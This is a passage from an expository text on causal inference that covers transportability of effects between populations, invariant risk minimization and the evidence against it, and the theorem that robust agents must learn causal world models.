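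These impossibility results hold for graphs without numerical assumptions. An analyst who also assumes, for instance, that some variables do not alter the treatment's effect can transport more effects than the graph alone permits.

### An algorithm that settles every diagram

In larger graphs it is hard to see which rules to apply in which order. The 2013 article by Bareinboim and Pearl gives an algorithm that takes a selection diagram and either returns a transport formula or proves that none exists. The algorithm splits the graph into groups of variables linked by hidden common causes and writes the effect as a product of one factor per group. It then computes each factor from the target's records or, if the mechanisms involved are the same in both populations, from the source experiment. If a factor can't be obtained either way, the algorithm stops and returns the part of the graph responsible,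 called an s-hedge.

Bareinboim and Pearl prove that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it. They also prove that the do-calculus is complete for this problem, as it is for effects within one population, so larger samples will not help when the algorithm fails.

For one diagram with two differences between the populations, the formula is

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P∗(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P∗(t)

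The terms with "do" come from the trial. Researchers need to know only the distribution of T and how Z varies with W in the target population. Two other variables in the graph do not appear in the formula, so no one has to measure them. Researchers can work all of this out before collecting any data, which may be the theory's most practical use.

### Combining several studies

Often several studies exist, but none was done in the target population. A conventional meta-analysis takes a weighted average of their results, which Pearl in 2012 likened to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". In the alternative, data fusion, researchers draw a selection diagram for each study and use only what that study shares with the target population.

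Suppose one hospital has randomized the drug but measured only the blood marker, while another has used a different treatment to set the marker at random and measured recovery. Neither trial alone is enough to determine the drug's effect on recovery. If the drug works only through the marker, and both the drug's effect on the marker and the marker's effect on recovery work the same way in the target population, then combining the marker's response from the first trial with the recovery rates from the second gives an effect of 12.5 points. Bareinboim and Pearl report that several studies can jointly determine an effect that no smaller group of them could. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) states this problem formally, with a separate list of variables that researchers can manipulate in each source population, and follows earlier work in calling it mz-transportability.

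A study may make the estimate of an effect more precise even if it cannot determine the effect. Pearl's example is an observational study of people whose ages differ from those in the target population. The study's average cannot be used for that population, but the study still adds data on how people of a given age respond.

Recent work has extended selection diagrams to other settings. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) applies them to networks in which one person's treatment can affect another's outcome, with one selection variable for differences between the people and another for differences in how they are connected. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses them to learn decision rules from logged data.

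### Bounds when exact transport fails

If the second hospital did not know its share of severe patients, it could not compute the drug's average effect on its patients exactly. It could still conclude that the effect lies between 5 points, if all its patients had mild cases, and 20 points, if all had severe ones, which would be enough to know that the drug helps. Deriving such limits is called partial transportability.

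The same reasoning applies to forecasts. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to find the highest error rate a predictor could have in a new population, given the training data and a selection diagram. The method fits a neural causal model to each population and requires the models to use the same version of every mechanism shared in the diagram. It then searches for the version of the new population in which the predictor does worst.

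In one of their examples, the outcome depends on ten recorded causes and a hidden factor. A variable W reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly in the two source populations but is pure noise in the target. Another variable, Z, is a consequence of the outcome. Three predictors had these error rates:

| Predictor uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
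| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The predictor that relied on W performed best in training but was little better than guessing in the target. In the worst target that the diagram allows, it would be wrong 90% of the time. The predictor with the lowest worst-case error, about 5%, uses Z and none of the causes. It predicts very well in every population, but changing Z would not change the outcome. Reliable prediction in new populations is therefore not evidence that changing a predictor's inputs would affect the outcome.

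Jalaldoust and colleagues also train predictors to minimize worst-case error, by repeatedly finding the target population where the predictor does worst and retraining on data from it. They tested this on images of handwritten digits whose color matched the label 90% of the time in one training population and 80% in another. Ordinary training produced a classifier with a worst-case error of about 95%, because the colors could be reversed in a target population. A method for finding stable predictors without a diagram had a worst-case error of 65%, and theirs had 25%, the same as a classifier given only gray images. The comparison favors their method, as the researchers acknowledge, because only their method was given a diagram marking color as unstable.

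Bounds are most useful when target data are scarce. In a simulation in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), a model with few examples from the target had lower error when it was restricted to what the diagram and the source data allowed. This advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew.

Bounds can also guide experiments in the target population. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) studies an agent that starts with bounds derived from other populations, then repeatedly chooses an action and observes the reward. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use such bounds to rule out actions before trying them. If data from elsewhere imply that 70% to 80% of patients would recover on one drug and 40% to 65% on another, there is no reason to try the second. Park and Lee prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning, but the limit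 depends on the bounds being valid, which in turn depends on the diagram being right.

### Whether anyone knows the diagram

All of this assumes that someone can draw the diagram. According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the standard theory requires both populations to have the same variables, the same causal graph and the same meaning for each intervention. The analyst must also know which mechanisms may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing this diagram takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal graph.

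Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that the economic practice of reweighting an effect by traits of the new population may require so much knowledge of that population that it defeats the purpose of extrapolating. Suppose smaller classes raise test scores by b + gW, where W is teacher quality. Reweighting corrects for a difference in W only if g is the same in both places, and it might not be. Extra tutoring, for example, may increase what students gain from school in one place and reduce it in another, where classmates look down on those who need tutoring. Reweighting by the amount of tutoring would then move the estimate in the wrong direction. To check g, researchers would have to study how the effect varies in the new population, and if they could do that, they would hardly need the original experiment. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

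Pearl and Bareinboim reply to such critics that everyone who extrapolates makes such assumptions, and that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A doctor who applies a trial's average effect to her own patients, for example, assumes that they don't differ from the trial's patients in any way that matters. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), finds multilevel models more natural for thinking about these problems. Such models pull the estimates for different populations toward one another, so using them also means assuming that the populations are somewhat alike. Pearl, in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), insists that the assumptions needed to combine studies are causal even when one of the studies is a trial. Gelman answered that he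 agreed that knowledge beyond the statistics was needed, and saw no reason to choose between statistical and causal thinking.

The reply is correct but does not fully answer Khosrowi, because an assumption can be explicit and still unsupported. How much the circle matters probably depends on the subject. Doctors at the second hospital can believe, based on what is known about the disease, that their severe patients respond to the drug as other severe patients do, without first measuring the drug's effect on them. The corresponding belief about schools is much less secure, because schools differ in norms and institutions. Khosrowi suggests that economists should use more qualitative evidence.

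The diagram can also be partly tested. If the two hospitals differed only in how patients report fatigue, the recovery rate among treated patients would be the same in both hospitals, and so would the rate among untreated patients. A clear difference between the hospitals in either rate would refute the diagram. An analyst who doubts that a mechanism is shared can add an arrow from S and check whether the conclusion still holds. Park and Lee partly relax the need for a known graph. They give a method for choosing actions when observation has narrowed the graph only to a set of candidates, but they treat this separately from transport between populations.

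### What the user of a learned model would need to know

If the second hospital bought a model, trained elsewhere, that estimates how much patients would benefit from the drug, its staff would need to know whether the model was trained on data from a trial or from ordinary records. If it was trained on ordinary records, they would also need a reason to believe its estimates even for the original patients. They would then need to know which traits change the drug's effect and how common those traits are among their own patients. They could reweight the estimates to match those patients only if the model gave separate estimates for severe and mild cases, not just an average of 12.5 points.

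They would also have to judge which mechanisms the two hospitals share. That includes whether "severe" refers to the same diagnosis and "treated" means the same dose at both.

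## The view that stability across environments reveals causes

Someone drawing a selection diagram for two hospitals must already know which mechanisms the hospitals share. Some researchers would prefer to learn this from the data. They reason that a mechanism usually persists when circumstances change, while a correlation created by how the data were collected often does not. If the relation between certain variables and an outcome holds in every environment, such as every hospital or every year, those variables are candidate causes of the outcome.

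*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the network can succeed in training by relying on the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If grass appears behind 80% of the cows in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow. Researchers usually shuffle all their examples together before training, which discards this clue.

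### Searching for a stable set of variables

In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned the idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. As *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) explains, the procedure assumes that each environment results from interventions on a common structural causal model, and that none of these interventions changes the outcome's own equation. The outcome must then depend on its direct causes in the same way in every environment. For each possible set of variables, the procedure fits a separate prediction rule in each environment and checks whether the errors have the same distribution in all of them. It reports as causes only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

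Suppose the first hospital in the drug example compares its records with those of a hospital that has the same mix of patients but gives the drug to half of the severe cases and half of the mild ones. The recovery rates would be:

| Variables used | First hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 66.25% |
| Drug (treated, untreated) | 65%, 72% | 72.5%, 60% |
| Severity (severe, mild) | 56%, 81% | 50%, 82.5% |
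| Drug and severity | 60%, 40%, 85%, 80% | 60%, 40%, 85%, 80% |

Only the last set is stable, so the procedure would correctly identify both the drug and severity as causes, without anyone having to draw a graph. The second hospital's different prescribing habits amount to an unplanned experiment, which provides information missing from the first hospital's records.

If neither hospital had recorded severity, no set would pass and the procedure would return no causes. The same would happen if the other hospital had better follow-up care that helped all its patients recover, because the mechanism behind the outcome would then differ between the hospitals. These failures are fairly safe, but the procedure often finds no causes even when some exist.

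### From a stable set to a stable representation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) because they wanted a method that would work on images. Invariant causal prediction assumes that the recorded variables are the ones that cause things, and a pixel isn't a plausible cause of anything. The number of sets of variables to check also doubles with every added variable. IRM instead learns its own features from the raw data, looking for ones whose relation to the outcome is stable across environments.

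They explain the idea with three variables:

- X₁ ← noise with variance s
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance s
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

Here X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. The value of s is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

Both X₁ and X₂ are noisy readings of Y. X₁ is off by noise of variance s, and X₂ by noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, 1/s and 1, and dividing these by their sum gives

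weight on X₁ = 1/(s + 1), weight on X₂ = s/(s + 1)

The weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. If the rule uses X₂ alone, its weight is s/(s + ½), which also differs between environments. Only the regression on X₁ alone gives the same weight, 1, in every environment. This is also the true effect, since raising X₁ by one unit from outside raises Y by one unit, and changing X₂ does not affect Y.

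Ordinary training pools the data and minimizes the average error, so it would put nearly all the weight on X₂. When s is 10, the best rule with both variables has a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. But where s is 0.1, the same rule would have an error of 0.83, compared with 0.1 for X₁ alone. The rule would also be useless if someone set X₂ to a million.

IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the inputs into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the average error in environment e. The objective has two levels:

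minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier w̄ gives a lower R_e(w̄∘Φ)

In the example, Φ can keep X₁ alone, because w = 1 is then the best classifier in both environments. It can't keep both variables as they are, because the best weights on them differ between environments. A predictor that meets the condition is called invariant.

The condition is hard to impose on a neural network because checking it requires solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, multiplied by a number λ, for classifiers that are not optimal. They first considered the squared distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, but this penalty can become very large near the correct solution. If Φ consists of X₁ and c times X₂, for example, the correct value of c is 0. As c shrinks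 toward 0, the best weight on cX₂ grows like 1/c to compensate, so the penalty grows without bound.

The slope of the error with respect to w is a better measure, since it is zero when w is optimal and changes smoothly with c. It has a loophole, though. Multiplying Φ by a tiny number and w by the inverse leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the slope tiny. The researchers closed the loophole by fixing w. Any fixed nonzero value will do, because Φ can absorb the difference, so they chose w = 1. The result is the practical version of the method, IRMv1:

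minimize Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ

The penalty is above zero whenever multiplying all of a rule's predictions by some constant would reduce its error in any environment. The rule fitted where s is 10 is penalized because, where s is 20, its error would fall if every prediction were about 2% larger. Rescaling can't improve the rule that uses X₁ alone in either environment. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ordinary training.

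Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. They had no such theorem for nonlinear models. In simulations with ten causes and ten effects of the outcome, their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), recovered the true weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction.

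### Colored digits

Their test of nonlinear models, Colored MNIST, uses a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label at most 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green. The color matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

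| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied on color, so it did much worse than guessing when the colors were reversed. IRM did nearly as well as the network that never saw color.

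The result is less impressive than it looks because of how the original researchers chose the settings for IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that they tried random settings and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy across environments, including the test environment, which nobody has in advance in practice. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with many random settings, using squared error, and IRMv1 still clearly beat ordinary training. But when they chose among the networks by the training objective alone, the chosen network did notably worse on the test environment than predicting zero every time.

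### A rule that passes the check without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues also found that IRMv1 can fail at its own task. They reduced Colored MNIST to two signals, one for the digit and one for the color, each equal to +1 or −1. The label is also +1 or −1. The digit signal is wrong 10% of the time everywhere, while the color signal is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. With unlimited data, the losses (half the mean squared error) are:

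| Predictor | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predictor trained with the full objective ignores color, as intended. The IRMv1 predictor relies on color even more than the ordinarily trained one does, and has a higher loss in the test environment. For any given image, all three predict the same label because the digit is the stronger signal, but they assign it different probabilities.

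This happens because scaling all the predictions at once is too weak a check. When both signals are +1, the IRMv1 rule predicts 0.96. The average label in those cases is 0.95 in one training environment, 0.93 in the other, and 0 in the test environment, so the relation isn't stable. But when the signals disagree, the rule errs in the opposite direction, and the two errors exactly cancel in the slope. They cancel however often color is wrong, so adding training environments doesn't rule it out. Kamath and colleagues proved that the full objective needs only two environments here. In trials with neural networks, which don't find the exact optimum, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training on this version of the task.

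### How many environments it takes

Even the full objective can fail if there are too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues study data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies across environments. They prove that in the linear case, IRM finds the best predictor based only on stable features if and only if there are more training environments than unstable features.

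With fewer environments, unstable features can combine into something that looks stable. Suppose that when the label is +1, feature A averages 3 and feature B averages 1 in one environment, while A averages 1 and B averages 3 in a second. When the label is −1, the averages have the opposite signs. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but A + B averages 4 for the label +1 and −4 for the label −1 in both. IRM would use the sum because it improves predictions and has the same relation to the label in both environments. In a new environment where A and B each average −2 for the label +1, a model using the sum would tend to predict the wrong label. A third training environment would normally reveal that the sum is unstable.

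An image may have thousands of unstable features, but few datasets have thousands of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that their own theorem required more environments as the representation grew. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments had been enough in their experiments.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on almost all the training data and all available features on other data. Its penalty is tiny, so it scores almost the same as the correct predictor on the IRM objective. In an environment far enough from the training environments, it behaves like a model trained the ordinary way, and its accuracy is close to zero if the unstable correlations reverse. If the training environments covered all the possibilities, IRM would be safe, but so would ordinary training. The construction proves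 that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that it depends on environments that barely overlap, so that the predictor can in effect memorize them.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, later compared it with other methods for handling new environments on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets. According to Kamath and colleagues' summary, ordinary training with current models and data augmentation did as well as anything else. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that ordinary training also did as well as most methods on another benchmark, WILDS, though the paper's own new method did somewhat better on almost all the datasets.

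These comparisons test training methods, and a method might fail because it doesn't find the causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by selecting the causal variables themselves. They took 16 prediction tasks, on outcomes such as income, voting, diabetes and hospital deaths, and trained models on some natural divisions of each dataset and tested them on others. Using published research, they sorted the variables into those that almost certainly affect the outcome, a broader "arguably causal" group, and the rest. For diabetes, they classed sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity and diet as arguably causal, because people also change their habits in response to diabetes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

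In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable were the most accurate, up to statistical error, on both familiar and new data. The drop in accuracy from familiar to new data was significantly smaller with all variables in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal variables in just one task, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In the five tasks with recorded effects of the outcome, adding these effects to the causal variables improved predictions on new data.

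Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough environments. None improved on ordinary training with the arguably causal variables. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where they applied it.

Part of the causal models' poor showing probably comes from how little they had to work with. For two tasks with intensive-care data, the strict causal list had 5 of 7,491 variables. The broader list did much better. On eight similar tasks, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, report these average accuracies on new data:

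| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ordinary tree-based method) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

So discarding variables that are clearly not causes reduces performance only slightly, at least for XGBoost, but doesn't improve it. The comparison puts IRM at somewhat of a disadvantage, because these averages are over random settings and IRM depends heavily on the choice of λ.

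### Why causal variables did not win

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved that a predictor based on a stable set of variables is optimal in an adversarial setting, where the new environment may be the worst one possible. The theory does not imply that causal variables always predict best, and most new environments are milder than the worst case. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the rule fitted where s is 10 predicts better than X₁ alone until s falls below about 0.83, a twelvefold drop. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt likewise found that causal variables gave the best predictions only after a strong shift. They did not dispute the theory, but they doubted that its assumptions hold in data like theirs, and argued that its proponents should produce real datasets where causal methods succeed.

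The replies have mostly explained the result without overturning it. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reexamined the three datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the variables that Nastl and Hardt had labeled causal, such as place of birth and race as predictors of income, were those whose relation to the outcome changed most between environments. For many non-causal variables, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors were confounding the relations.

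They also ran a simulation in which a model that used only the causal variable did worse than one that used every variable, until the other variables' relation to the outcome reversed. But in their equation, the supposedly non-causal variables help produce the outcome just as the causal one does. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of dropping unstable variables, which can themselves be causal.

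Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. The relation between recorded causes and the outcome then changes from state to state, even if the underlying mechanism is the same. A variable that doesn't cause the outcome can still improve predictions by standing in for the hidden confounder, as fatigue would for severity in the drug example. This account is plausible, but their evidence that it applies to the benchmarks is weaker. They infer hidden confounding because every kind of statistical shift is present, but a change in the outcome's own mechanism could also produce such shifts.

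A different reply is that the benchmarks are unsuitable. On many of them, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. We would expect the opposite if models were relying on correlations that break down elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that an average over all the new data can hide groups of examples where such correlations do harm.

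Both points are fair, but neither shows how often harmful shifts occur in practice. If researchers keep only the benchmarks where misleading correlations reverse, methods that ignore those correlations will look good on them. Someone who expects a mild shift and cares only about accuracy still has good reason to use every variable.

### Stable predictors, causal predictors and correct effects

Most of this dispute is about whether causes help with prediction. Whether a stable predictor can guide action is a separate question, which depends on three claims that are easy to confuse: that the predictor is stable, that it uses causes, and that it estimates effects correctly.

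A predictor can be stable without using causes. In the example from Jalaldoust and colleagues in the previous section, an effect of the outcome predicted the outcome with an error of 3% to 5% in every population. Symptoms can likewise predict a disease equally well in many hospitals, even though treating a symptom may not cure the disease. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the stable features in their model could just as well be effects of the label as causes of it.

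Some advocates overlook this possibility. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) presents a theorem that any algorithm guaranteed to work in new environments must encode causal structure. In one step of the proof, Fokoué calls a feature whose relation to the outcome never changes "invariant and hence causal", but the symptoms are a counterexample. (A theorem about agents that act well under every shift reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument.) Fokoué also states that IRM recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. The results of Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that this condition will rarely hold for data such as images.

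Searching for stability may still make a method more likely to pick causes. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) compares a rule-learning method with and without a stability requirement. When allowed ten variables, the version with the requirement chose more causal variables on four of six real datasets and tied on one. This support is modest and depends on the researchers' judgment of which variables are causal.

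Using only causes also doesn't guarantee that a predictor will be stable across environments. Nastl and Hardt point out, for example, that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

A predictor can be stable and use only causes, yet still give the wrong effect. Suppose a hundred hospitals have the same mix of patients and follow the same prescribing guideline as the first hospital, and none of them records severity. In every one, 65% of treated patients and 72% of untreated patients recover. The drug is a real cause of recovery, and its relation to recovery is perfectly stable, so IRM would accept a predictor based on it. But that predictor makes the drug appear to lower the recovery rate by 7 points, when it actually raises it by 12.5. Invariant causal prediction would report no causes, because predicting 68.5% for everyone is equally stable, and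 so the drug is not in every set of variables that passes the stability test.

Even without confounding, a reader can also misinterpret a stable predictor. If the drug works only by correcting a blood marker, the direct causes of recovery are the marker and severity. A predictor that uses just these two would be stable and would correctly describe what happens if someone changes the marker, but it would give the drug no weight. A doctor who concluded from this that the drug has no effect would be wrong by 12.5 points.

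A stable predictor gives correct effects if its inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome, no hidden factor affects both these causes and the outcome, and the outcome's mechanism stays the same. Even then, it gives only the effects of setting the direct causes themselves. Data from several environments can reveal some violations of these conditions, as when recovery rates among treated patients differ between two hospitals with different prescribing habits. But the data can't reveal a hidden factor that works the same way in every environment.

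With images and other raw data, it is also unclear what the variables are. Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover the underlying variables that affect one another, such as an animal and its surroundings, rather than pixels. IRM was an early step, but it doesn't determine its features uniquely. Arjovsky and colleagues note that if one transforms the features in any reversible way and undoes the transformation in the classifier, every prediction stays the same. So good predictions can't show that a feature corresponds to something a person could change.

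Researchers can rarely check the learned variables against the true ones, so they often use accuracy in new environments as a substitute. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a benchmark can serve this purpose only if the misleading correlations reverse, or become weak enough, in the new environment. Colored MNIST meets this condition because its designers set how color correlates with the label in each environment.

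## The view that robust agents must have learned a causal model

Methods like IRM try to make a predictor robust by finding causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) instead start from robustness. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they prove that any agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The result does not depend on the agent's design or training. If it applied to systems in use, people could infer that a system has causal knowledge from its good performance alone.

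### What the theorem assumes

The agent observes some variables and makes one decision. It then receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible decision rule minus that of its own rule. For example, if the best rule would achieve a recovery rate of 72% and the agent's rule achieves 70%, its regret is 2 percentage points.

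The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as setting everyone's temperature to 37°C, raising it by one degree, or swapping yes and no. Richens and Everitt chose these because they make sense whichever way the causal arrows run. A rule that set patients' fatigue according to the severity of their disease would be circular if fatigue caused severity. A mixture of local interventions applies one of them with some probability and another the rest of the time. The agent knows which mixture is being applied but cannot retrain.

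The task must also be unmediated, meaning that the decision does not affect any variable that affects the utility. Labeling a photograph is unmediated because the label doesn't change what the photograph shows, but steering a robot is mediated. Finally, the best decision must depend on the circumstances, or the agent would not need to know anything about them.

Under these assumptions, the optimal decision rules for all mixtures of local interventions almost always determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions have measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is when a variable changes how widely the utility varies but not its average, and so never affects which decision is best.

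If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its regret. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

### Reading a causal graph from an agent's choices

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the side effects of the drug in the running example are as bad as losing 15 points of recovery. The drug raises recovery by 20 points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones, so treating a severe case is worth 5 points and treating a mild one −10. An agent must decide whether to treat everyone or no one. Half the patients have severe cases and half are fatigued. Of the fatigued patients, 80% have severe cases, compared with 20% of the rest. An observer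 knows all this, but not whether severity causes fatigue or fatigue makes the disease severe.

Let p be the share of severe patients if someone removed everyone's fatigue. Treating everyone would then be worth 5p − 10(1 − p), or 15p − 10. If someone instead made every case severe, treating everyone would be worth 5. Now mix the two interventions, removing fatigue with probability q and making all cases severe otherwise. The value of treating everyone is

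q(15p − 10) + 5(1 − q)

When q is 0, the agent should treat everyone. As q rises, the value of treating falls, and the best decision switches when that value reaches zero. At that point, p = 1 − 1/(3q), so the observer can compute p from the q at which the agent stops treating.

| | Severity causes fatigue | Fatigue causes severity |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients after removing fatigue (p) | 50% | 20% |
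| Value of treating everyone then | −2.5 | −7 |
| Agent stops treating at | q = 0.67 | q = 0.42 |

An agent that stops at 0.67 behaves correctly if removing fatigue leaves severity unchanged. In the general proof, Richens and Everitt repeat this step with many interventions. They start with the variables that directly affect the utility and work back to the causes of those variables, then to the causes of those causes.

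The observer can infer less when the agent's regret may be larger. If severity causes fatigue and the agent's regret can be as high as half a point, the agent might switch anywhere between q = 0.60 and q = 0.73. The observer could then place p only between 44% and 55%, which still rules out the other graph. But an agent that never gives the drug loses at most 5 points in any environment, so if a regret of 5 points counts as good performance, an agent can perform well without any information about fatigue.

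Richens and Everitt tested a version of this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a yes-or-no decision. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Richens and Everitt computed the agents' decisions from the true environments and added errors, instead of training agents. The test therefore supports the method of inferring a causal model from robust decisions, but it is not evidence that any trained system makes such decisions.

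The procedure also takes the utility function as known, and in an unmediated task this function already includes the action's effect. In the worked case, the observer had to know the drug's effect on each kind of patient. The original theorem therefore covers causal relations in the agent's surroundings, such as those between diseases and symptoms, but not the effect of a drug that works by changing the patient's condition. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to mediated tasks, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later proved such an extension.

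### Where the causal knowledge has to come from

The causal hierarchy theorem says that observation almost never determines the effects of all interventions. Richens and Everitt's theorem is consistent with this because it starts from an agent's good decisions under interventions, which are themselves information about interventions. Surprisingly, knowing only the best decision under each intervention is enough to determine how all the relevant variables respond to one another.

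The theorem does not explain how an agent could learn to make such decisions, and it implies that some kinds of training cannot produce them. Richens and Everitt give the example of a label that causes its features, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose a model must predict whether a patient's disease is severe from whether the patient is fatigued. With enough records, it can learn that 80% of fatigued patients have severe disease. Then a new sleeping pill makes every patient tired. If severity causes fatigue, 50% of these tired patients have severe disease, but if fatigue causes severity, 80% do. The records fit both possibilities, so no method that learns from the records alone can guarantee a good prediction in both cases.

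Finding the direction of the arrow requires other information. Assumptions about the form of the equations or unlabeled data from a new setting can sometimes provide it. For example, if an outside event changes how many patients have severe illness, and the share with fatigue changes too, then severity must affect fatigue.

### Whether the agent contains the model

Richens and Everitt call an agent's decision rule "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. An Alignment Forum post, *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, objects that the phrase "world model" suggests the agent contains a model that it consults when deciding. The theorem shows only that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent. A huge table listing the best decision for every mixture of interventions would also satisfy the theorem. The table would contain enough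 information to answer other causal questions, but someone would have to reconstruct the causal model to get the answers.

The post also calls it unnatural that the agent knows directly which intervention occurred, since real agents must detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt make the good point that knowing about the change only makes the task easier, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also required for the harder one.

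The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired state, as a thermostat does. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) repeats the common criticism that Conant and Ashby define "model" and "good" loosely and that their proof doesn't clearly establish the claim in the title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues write in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The "model" in the theorem can also be trivial, such as a rule that takes the same action in every state.

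As a replacement, Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its inputs. However, these beliefs may also be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system. Richens and Everitt's result is more informative because the model it recovers must match the true causal relations, but it requires much more of the agent.

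### Agents that pursue many goals

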